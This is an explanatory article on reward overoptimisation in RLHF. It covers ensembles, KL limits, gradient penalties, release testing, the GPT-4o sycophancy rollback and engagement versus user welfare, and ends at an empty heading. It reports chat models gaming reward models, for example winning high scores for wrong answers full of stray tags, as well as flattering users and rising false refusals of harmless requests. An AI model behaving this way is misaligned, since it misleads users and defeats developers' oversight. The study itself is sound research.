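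Theory gives only rough guidance on the size of the budget. With 300,000 comparisons that are all relevant to every prompt, Aouad and colleagues' upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, while the procedure they prove works well stops at 6.7. A company also doesn't know how many of its comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, and reinforcement learning needs more nats than best-of-n for the same gain. The theory is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked. Because the useful distance grows with the logarithm of the data, doubling the number of comparisons justifies adding at most about 0.7 nats.

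A KL penalty alone can prevent overoptimisation, but it can also limit improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model with PPO against a much smaller reward model, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. They reversed a quarter of the preference labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree. The decline in gold score disappeared only when the penalty had a weight of 0.2, and at that weight the chat model missed much of the possible improvement.

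The Wasserstein paper objects to KL limits for a more basic reason. If the reward is wrong, a chat model kept close to its starting point is still optimising the wrong reward, only over a smaller range, so developers should correct the reward instead. This is true, but it doesn't justify dropping the limit from chat training, because the paper's examples of successful training without a KL penalty use rule-based rewards, which do not become less reliable as the model moves away from its starting point.

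### Stopping on a held-out reward model

A company can also stop training when the chat model's scores no longer improve on a second reward model that was not used in training. The company sets aside some of its comparisons, fits the second model to them and scores the checkpoints with both reward models. If the win rate climbs from 60 to 66 per cent under the reward model used in training but stays at 58 per cent under the second, the latest gain probably comes from the first model's errors.

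A held-out reward model requires setting aside comparisons, which the training reward model then can't use. Its main weakness is that two models fitted to similar data can make the same mistakes, as Meta's pairwise model may have done with V12. A held-out model is more useful if its data and the language model it was built from differ from those of the training reward model.

Even perfect early stopping can only pick the best point on the path that training took. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to summarise Reddit posts, and its gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, then declined. Their own method, which changes the updates themselves, reached a higher gold score than stopping at that peak would have.

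### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models fitted to the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree about familiar responses and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is a rough measure of how far to trust a score. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the scores for one response, Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

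$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{weighted}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i).$$

Suppose five reward models score a sensible reply at 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. They score a gushing reply at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8, because one of them overrates gushing. The gushing reply has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1.5. The sensible reply scores higher under both the worst-case rule, 1.3 against 0.9, and the weighted rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1.49 against 0.67.

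In best-of-n experiments with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with the worst-case or weighted rule, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the reward models' scores did not prevent it when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and weighted rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. That weight was a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed. Four or five reward models worked about equally well, and three did noticeably worse.

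Ono and colleagues got much worse results from ensembles. They used the weighted rule with three reward models that together were about the size of the single model they replaced. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the chat model's response to a reference response. AdvPO and SignCert-PO are other methods described below, and AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions.

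| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

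On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model every time. This may be partly because Ono and colleagues used three members, a number that had also given Coste and colleagues disappointing results. Larger members did not improve the result for the Pythia 1B model, so small members were not the whole problem.

Ensembles can't catch an error that all their members share. Ono and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which reports that training still exploits a spurious feature when every member rewards it. Members that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share such errors.

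Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the members of an ensemble can have different baselines. If one member scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the lowest score will nearly always be that member's, and the ensemble becomes, in effect, a single reward model. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt before combining the scores avoids this.

The main drawback is the computing power required. Fitting five reward models takes little compared with pretraining a larger one, but every response then needs five scores. For a company like Meta, whose reward model has 70 billion parameters, that means running reward models totalling 350 billion parameters alongside the chat model.

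### Lowering doubtful scores without an ensemble

Other methods aim for similar caution with one reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. Training then uses a score that allows for the uncertainty. For example, suppose the distribution is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and an imaginary opponent may shift it to lower the expected score, at a cost of $\eta$ per nat. The resulting score is

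$$m - \frac{v}{2\eta},$$

which has the same form as the weighted ensemble rule. This needs only one model, but the model has to estimate its own uncertainty correctly on unfamiliar responses, and those are exactly the responses on which its scores are doubtful.

AdvPO, a 2024 method that Ono and colleagues include in their comparison, estimates uncertainty from how unusual a response's representation is in the reward model's last layer, then trains against a pessimistic score. With Pythia 1B, it did much better than the GRPO variant, and it scored higher with both models on AlpacaFarm. On summaries, it did worse with Qwen 1.5B and made almost no difference with Qwen 3B. Each training step took 45 to 53 per cent longer, and the method needs access to the reward model's training data. Pessimism can also be applied to best-of-n sampling, as in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block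 and colleagues, 2025), which Aouad and colleagues mention among the approaches that can reduce overoptimisation.

Reward shaping, a simpler method, compresses extreme scores before training uses them, for instance by replacing a score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of an ordinary reply to the same prompt. Among the retired sea captain's four replies, the joke was mistakenly scored at 20 instead of 2, which raised the group's average so much that training would have discouraged the good question, scored at 1.0. With $r_0 = 0.5$, the shaped scores are 1.00 for the joke, 0.62 for the question, 0.50 for "Well done" and 0.12 for the list of tips. Their average is 0.56, so training again encourages the question.

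Shaping takes almost no compute, and it limits how much one huge error can distort an update. But it leaves the order of the replies unchanged, so it will not correct a reward model that ranks a padded reply slightly above a concise one, and best-of-n will select the same reply as before.

### Changing the update

Two methods from 2026 change how the chat model learns from the reward model's scores without changing the reward model itself. One of them, Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO, guards against advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce bad replies. An error in the size of an advantage makes the update too strong or too weak.

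A typical reward model turns each reply into a list of numbers $h$, its features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Changing the weights slightly has more effect on the advantage of a reply whose features are far from the group's average $\bar h$. The smallest change in the weights that could reverse the sign of reply $j$'s advantage $A_j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

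SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error the company wants to guard against. Suppose a joke and a gushing reply both have an advantage of 1.5, but the joke's features are 3 units from the average and the gushing reply's are 15. This makes $\Delta$ 0.5 for the joke and 0.1 for the gushing reply. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training encourages the joke less and discourages the gushing reply.

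In the table above, SignCert-PO did best in four of the five columns. It nearly tripled the smallest model's win rate but did not improve Qwen 1.5B on summaries. BSPO, which changes how the reward model is fitted, reached 78.3 per cent there. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen 3B, SignCert-PO's lead over the starting model was within the variation between runs. Its training steps took about as long as the ordinary method's.

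SignCert-PO does not replace a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. They also chose every method's settings using the gold model's win rates, and a company would need human judgements to do the same. The method may slow the learning of good replies that differ from the others in their group, because it treats any unusual reply as doubtful. If the reward model is wrong about a reply whose features are close to average, the method may not reduce that reply's weight at all.

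Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the size of the gradient instead of the distance moved. A large gradient means that a small change in the chat model's parameters would change the expected score a lot, so the penalty steers training away from narrow peaks in the score and towards broad, flat ones. Narrow peaks are suspect because true quality rarely depends on tiny details of a reply, whereas a reward model's error may depend on an exact piece of formatting.

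They tested this on AlpacaFarm with three sizes of Qwen model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference responses was 44.2 per cent with neither penalty, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 59.2 per cent with the gradient penalty. With the smaller models, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by less than two percentage points. All these runs also used early stopping, so the penalties improved on early stopping alone. In one set of mathematics experiments, the gradient penalty increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1 per cent slower.

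Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current chat model at regular intervals. This raised a Pythia 1B model's win rate on summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and a fixed reference did worse at every penalty weight. In each interval, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the chat model's responses. This suggests that moving further does not always make the reward less reliable. However, the method requires training well past the point where the reward stops rising, which takes many more updates, and it gave no improvement with Qwen 1.5B.

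The size of the gradient could serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. In an experiment where a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, the gradient grew just as the chat model began to get high scores for wrong answers full of stray brackets and invented tags. However, the gradient penalty steers training towards flat peaks whether or not the reward is right there. If a reward model broadly favours flattery, a flattering chat model may sit on a wide, flat peak where the gradient is too small to reveal the problem.

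All these experiments used chat models with at most a few billion parameters and a language model in place of human judges. A company running a much larger model can most safely start with a measured KL budget and a held-out reward model, because neither changes how training works. SignCert-PO and the gradient penalty take little enough compute to try on a copy of the same run.

### A decision between three checkpoints

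In this invented example, a company has saved three checkpoints from one training run. It tests each on 4,000 user prompts and 4,000 internal prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The held-out reward model has also scored the checkpoints' responses to the user prompts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate, user prompts | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| Win rate, internal prompts | 55% | 58% | 49% |
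| Held-out model's win rate, user prompts | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Divergence from start of round (nats) | 4 | 9 | 31 |

C has the best score on the measure that training optimised, but it should not go forward. Between B and C, the chat model moved another 22 nats, and its win rate with the held-out model did not improve. The win rate on internal prompts fell by nine points, leaving a gap of 20 points between the two kinds of traffic. A win rate of 69 per cent would not by itself be enough to reject C, since V14 did very well with 68.1. If C had won 60 per cent on internal prompts and 65 per cent with the held-out model, the company should have asked people to compare it with B.

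B beats A on all three win rates, by more than sampling error would explain, and its divergence is still moderate. Before choosing it, the company breaks down B's 63 per cent win rate by type of request. B wins 90 per cent of the time on romantic roleplay, which makes up a tenth of the prompts, and 60 per cent on everything else. A 90 per cent win rate is equivalent to best-of-9, so the chat model has changed much more on roleplay than the average implies.

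The company therefore has people compare A's and B's replies to a few hundred roleplay prompts, without telling them which model wrote each reply. If they prefer B's, B becomes the candidate for release. If they find that B ends every reply with the same declaration of love, the company makes A the candidate instead and adds those comparisons to the next round's preference data.

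## Testing a candidate before and after release

Reward models provide most of the evaluation before a company picks a checkpoint. The company then tests this candidate in other ways, usually starting with the quickest checks and ending with an A/B test on users.

### Checks before users see the model

A held-out reward model is the quickest check, because it can score thousands of replies without anyone reading them. In *Lecture 9* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, fitted a 52-billion-parameter reward model to each half and trained the chat model against only one of them. Comparing the two reward models' scores does not reveal errors common to both halves of the data, such as a bias towards long answers.

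People can find some of those errors by comparing the new model with the old one. Before launch, Meta's annotators chatted with both models at once, choosing the better of two replies at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random, because always continuing from the preferred reply could have favoured whichever model was winning. But the old model wrote about half of the earlier replies, so annotators could miss habits that build up when the new model writes every reply.

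Small improvements also take many judgements to detect. V2 to V7 beat their predecessors 51.3 per cent of the time on average, which is 1.3 points above an even split. Reducing the margin of error to 1.3 points requires about 5,700 independent judgements. Quick votes can reward style, too. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' replies. According to Lambert, the experimental version wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji and ranked second. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

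Behaviour metrics measure how often a model does something specific, such as refusing a harmless request. A program or a language model checks the replies to a fixed set of prompts. These metrics can reveal faults that an overall preference result hides. Annotators preferred Meta's V5 to V4 in 52.0 per cent of comparisons, the best result of any version up to then, yet false refusals on internal prompts had risen from 17 to 29 per cent. Behaviour metrics catch only faults that someone has thought to measure, and are most useful when the company keeps measuring those faults. Nie and colleagues write that emoji use returned to more appropriate levels after V12, but their full results table has no emoji figures for V13 to V15.

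### Losses on capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks test skills that social chat rarely uses. The table compares three of Meta's versions with Llama 3.1 70B, the model they started from. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | V2 | V7 | V14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
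| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

V7, the version Meta launched to the public, failed 33 per cent of the MBPP Python problems, compared with 14 per cent for the original model. The reward would hardly have reflected this, because annotators were judging which reply in a social chat was more engaging. An A/B test would probably miss it too, since few people ask a social chat character to write code.

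Most of the damage was already present in V2 rather than building up round by round. Later versions recovered most of the losses, except on MBPP, where V14 did worse than V2. On MATH, V14 was still nine points below the original. Nie and colleagues conclude that optimising for engagement did not catastrophically degrade general ability. That is fair for a companion character, but a general assistant that failed more than twice as many short programming tasks would be a much worse product. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, faced a similar choice and released a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of one with the highest chat scores.

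### Hands-on testing

In the last check before the A/B test, experienced staff talk to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls these sessions "vibe checks". Testers can notice a fault that no metric covers, such as a tone that becomes irritating after 20 minutes. A tester who has 100 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 3 per cent of them, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. Testers' impressions are also hard to weigh against metrics, especially when the metrics are good.

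### What the A/B test measures

In Meta's A/B tests, engagement breadth and depth are averages over different groups of people. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ was active in period $d$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ users and $D$ periods. Let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement over the test, such as the number of messages sent, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that total is above zero. Then

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

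Suppose one user is active on all seven days and sends 60 messages, another is active on two days and sends six, and a third user is inactive. Breadth is 9 active days out of a possible 21, or 43 per cent. Depth is 66 messages divided by the two active users, or 33. Meta reports relative changes, so a gain of 8.8 per cent would take breadth from 43 to about 47 per cent.

Depth can fall even though nobody uses the product less. Suppose each group in a test has 1,000 users. With the old model, 100 of them are active and send an average of 10 messages each. With the new model, 100 similar users do the same, and another 10 try the product and send an average of two messages each. Depth is then $1{,}020/110 \approx 9.3$, which is 7 per cent lower than with the old model. Conversely, a model that drove away its lightest users would raise depth.

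This happens because random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but depth compares only the active users in each group, and the model affects who is active. A company can guard against this by also reporting engagement per assigned user, which in this example rises from 1.00 to 1.02 messages. More light users probably do not explain the loss of depth in V12, because V12's breadth hardly changed.

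### Confidence intervals for a ratio

The gain from a new model is a ratio of two measured averages, so its confidence interval has to allow for error in both. Nie and colleagues use Fieller's theorem, a result from 1954. Let $\hat\mu_T$ and $\hat\mu_C$ be the averages for the test and control groups, with standard errors $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_C$. If the true ratio is $r$, then $\hat\mu_T - r\hat\mu_C$ should differ from zero only by chance. The 95 per cent interval therefore contains every $r$ for which

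$$|\hat\mu_T - r\hat\mu_C| \le 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + r^2\sigma_C^2}.$$

If depth is 10.4 with the new model and 10 with the old, the gain is 4 per cent. With a standard error of 0.1 for each average, the interval runs from 1.2 to 6.9 per cent. In a small pilot with standard errors of 1, it would run from −21 to 37 per cent, which extends further above the estimate than below it. An ordinary symmetrical interval would not show this asymmetry. The asymmetry is slight in Meta's large tests, where V14's interval for breadth extends 2.3 points below the estimate and 2.4 above.

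The standard errors must come from totals for each user, as Meta's do. Someone who was active on Monday is more likely to be active on Tuesday, so treating the seven days as seven independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

### Seven days and the novelty effect

Meta's tests run for a week, which covers each day of the week once but is too short to show whether a gain lasts. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes the novelty effect, in which users respond more strongly to a feature while it is unfamiliar, so a short test overstates its long-term benefit.

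Short tests seem prone to overstate how much more engaging users find chat models with a warm manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. If the gap closed steadily, a test covering only the first week's five sessions would have put it at about 10 points.

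One way to detect a novelty effect is to calculate the gain for each day and look for a trend. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that does this, but notes that a test begun at a weekend can produce a very similar trend. It also reports that big changes which users want to explore are especially prone to novelty effects. Meta's introduction of image generation fits that description. It raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in a seven-day test, but Nie and colleagues give no daily figures, so curiosity may explain some of the gain. A company could check this by keeping a small random group on the old version for another month or two.

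### Choosing the best of several candidates

Testing several candidates and releasing the winner creates another bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025) explains that extreme results are more likely to be selected even when they come from sampling noise. Suppose five models are equally good and the company measures each in a separate test with a standard error of one percentage point. The best of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear, on average, about 1.2 points better than it is.

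Requiring a statistically significant result has a similar effect. If a model's true gain is 1 point and the standard error is also 1 point, the result is significantly positive only when the measured gain exceeds 1.96 points. Measured gains above that threshold are 2.5 points on average. With a true gain of 4 points, nearly every test passes and the bias almost disappears. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that the bias typically grows with sampling error and with the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

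When the candidates' results are equally noisy, the one with the best result is still the best choice. The bias in that result matters more when a company is deciding whether any candidate should replace the current model. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this decision from picking the best of many new options. Testing the winner again on new users gives an unbiased estimate. Without a second test, the company can adjust the first estimate towards the average gain from past candidates. If true gains have averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the candidate's first test shows a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1, the best estimate is 3 points, halfway between the two.

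Choosing the candidate with the best test result can't fully explain Meta's largest gains. V14's gain in breadth was 8.8 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Even if V14 had scored highest among five equally good candidates, selection would account for only about 1.4 points of that gain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these corrections would have stopped the best-known failure of release testing, because OpenAI's candidate really was more popular. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. For an update, it tests many small training changes separately, combines them in one model and evaluates the result.

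The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). In some cases, the model's memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse.

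Testing each change separately can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one. The thumbs signal adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply, and memory adds another 0.5 by making its praise more personal. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points and training makes flattery more common.

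The combined model did well on most offline evaluations, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model with good results, and it released the model.

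The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and more of them came back each day. OpenAI says hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees told the reporters that the team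 responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

If the newspaper's account is right, the way OpenAI chose among candidates was a second possible source of flattery. Choosing the candidate with the most return visits is best-of-n selection with engagement as the score, so it would favour a flattering model even if no candidate had been trained on thumbs data. The rollback did not fully remove the fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the version OpenAI had just restored. A test that compares a candidate only with its predecessor can't reveal a fault that both share.

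OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned trials in which volunteers would try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

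### Why the A/B test could not expose the fault

An A/B test can expose an error in the reward only if users do not share it. Let $q$ be how much good a reply does the user and $f$ how flattering it is. Suppose the reward and the user's tendency to come back both equal $q + 0.5f$. An update that raises $f$ by 1 and lowers $q$ by 0.2 then increases both the reward and the number of return visits, while doing users less good. A larger test would only measure the misleading gain more precisely. The A/B test exposed the reward model's error on V12 because users did not share it.

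Experiments suggest that users share the bias towards flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an A/B test that counted ratings and return visits, the sycophantic model would probably have won. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

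To catch sycophancy, a company needs a measure that does not depend on the user's approval. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average across the 11 AI models they tested, 51 per cent of responses said the poster was not at fault. A company could run the same test before and after an update. The readers' verdicts reflect the norms of one forum, but an increase of several percentage points would still be a reason to delay the release.

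### Engagement and users' welfare

Even a lasting gain in engagement does not show that users are better off. People may come back more often because the chat model cheers them up, or because they find it harder to stop. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT use relates to emotional well-being.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Participants who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and whether people used voice or text, but participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long chats. Average loneliness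 fell slightly over the study, but there was no comparison group of non-users, so the fall can't be attributed to ChatGPT.

The randomised part of the trial is more reassuring, though hard to interpret. People given a voice designed to be engaging used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and were less lonely and less dependent once the analysis adjusted for time spent. But a more engaging model can increase the time people spend using it, and the adjustment leaves out any harm caused by that extra time.

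The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that any harm is concentrated in a few people. It used automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed signs such as seeking emotional support or treating the model as human. The top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

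An A/B test is poorly suited to finding rare harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with a million users in each group, that is 700 people per group. If a new model raised the number by 10 per cent, to 770, the difference of 70 would be within the margin of error of about 75. The company would also have to be looking for those signs to see the difference at all.

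The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives stronger evidence about cause and effect because they randomly assigned how warm the model was. Relationship-seeking versions were more engaging, left people sadder when conversations ended and made them more interested in future AI companionship. After a month, emotional health was the same as with the relationship-avoiding versions, to within 0.05 standard deviations, and social health was similar. So a model can be more engaging without leaving people better off. But the trial fixed sessions at 5 to 10 minutes, so it could not show what happens when a warmer model leads people to chat for hours.

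Newer evidence covers a longer period but can't establish cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who engaged more heavily with the chatbots spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and the researchers measured all three at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

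There is also evidence that AI companions benefit users. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. In another study, though, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion.

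### The product makers' reply

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in the product. It says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time spent is often a sign of success. It still tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns, because these show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and consulted more than 90 physicians about difficult conversations.

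This argument is reasonable for an assistant that people use for tasks, since someone who gets bad tax advice may well go elsewhere next time. But HH also brought people back more often, so return visits can't be used to tell usefulness from flattery. Using this measure also puts pressure on later decisions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

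The argument is weaker for companion characters, because people often use them for the conversation itself. Nie and colleagues describe Meta's characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of well-being.

A company could directly measure a new model's effect on well-being by inviting users to join a panel, randomly assigning them to the old or new model and surveying them over several months. Phang and colleagues argue that experiments on emotional well-being should include only users who have agreed to take part. A panel with about 6,300 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average well-being. It would still be too small to detect harm to one user in a thousand, so the company would also need to invite additional heavy users and analyse their results separately.

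## Repeating the loop over many versions

A fault that gets past testing reaches users, and the next round starts with conversations that contain it. People may notice the fault and rate those replies lower, or the next version may learn it again from the previous version's replies. What a company carries over from one round to the next largely determines whether repeating the loop corrects overoptimisation or makes it build up.

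Developers were already working in rounds by 2022. That year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic repeatedly refitted their reward model to new comparisons because, as Wolf and colleagues explain, it had been trained on too few high-scoring responses to score them reliably. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as another early example.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

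Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed controlled test of repetition. Their chat model had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected the gold model's preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the chat model for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

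Repeating the loop reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the chat model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. When the chat model was restarted each round, the score stayed positive at that distance in the fourth round. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and every setting still showed some overoptimisation at the end.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, beating both using only the latest batch and taking an equal sample from every batch, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000, so much of its advantage may have come from having more data.

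The latest-batch setting is better evidence that repetition itself helps. Its fourth reward model learned from no more comparisons than its first, yet it led to much less overoptimisation because the later comparisons used replies from a chat model that had already been trained against a reward model. Those replies resembled the ones the new reward model would have to score. A run that collected all 4,000 comparisons at the start would have shown how much the rounds help beyond providing a larger dataset, but Wolf and colleagues do not report one.

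At the smaller size, averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both did nearly as well as pooling the data. A likely weakness of these combinations is that the older reward models score replies unlike any they were trained on.

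The remaining choice was where to start the chat model. Restarting from the original supervised model each round was the most robust option. Continuing from the previous round's result was the worst. That model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A compromise set the new starting parameters to

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

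where $\theta_{k-1}$ is the previous round's result. Setting $\eta$ to 0 restarts the model and setting it to 1 continues from the last result. Intermediate values gave steady improvement on average, but they did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy, meaning that the chat model's replies had become too predictable for their scores to differ much. New comparisons don't help much, because both replies in each pair contain the same fault. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem in repeated DPO, where the model trained in each round usually becomes the reference model for the next. If noisy preferences have biased that model, the bias carries into the next objective and can grow.

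### How far small models can guide a product

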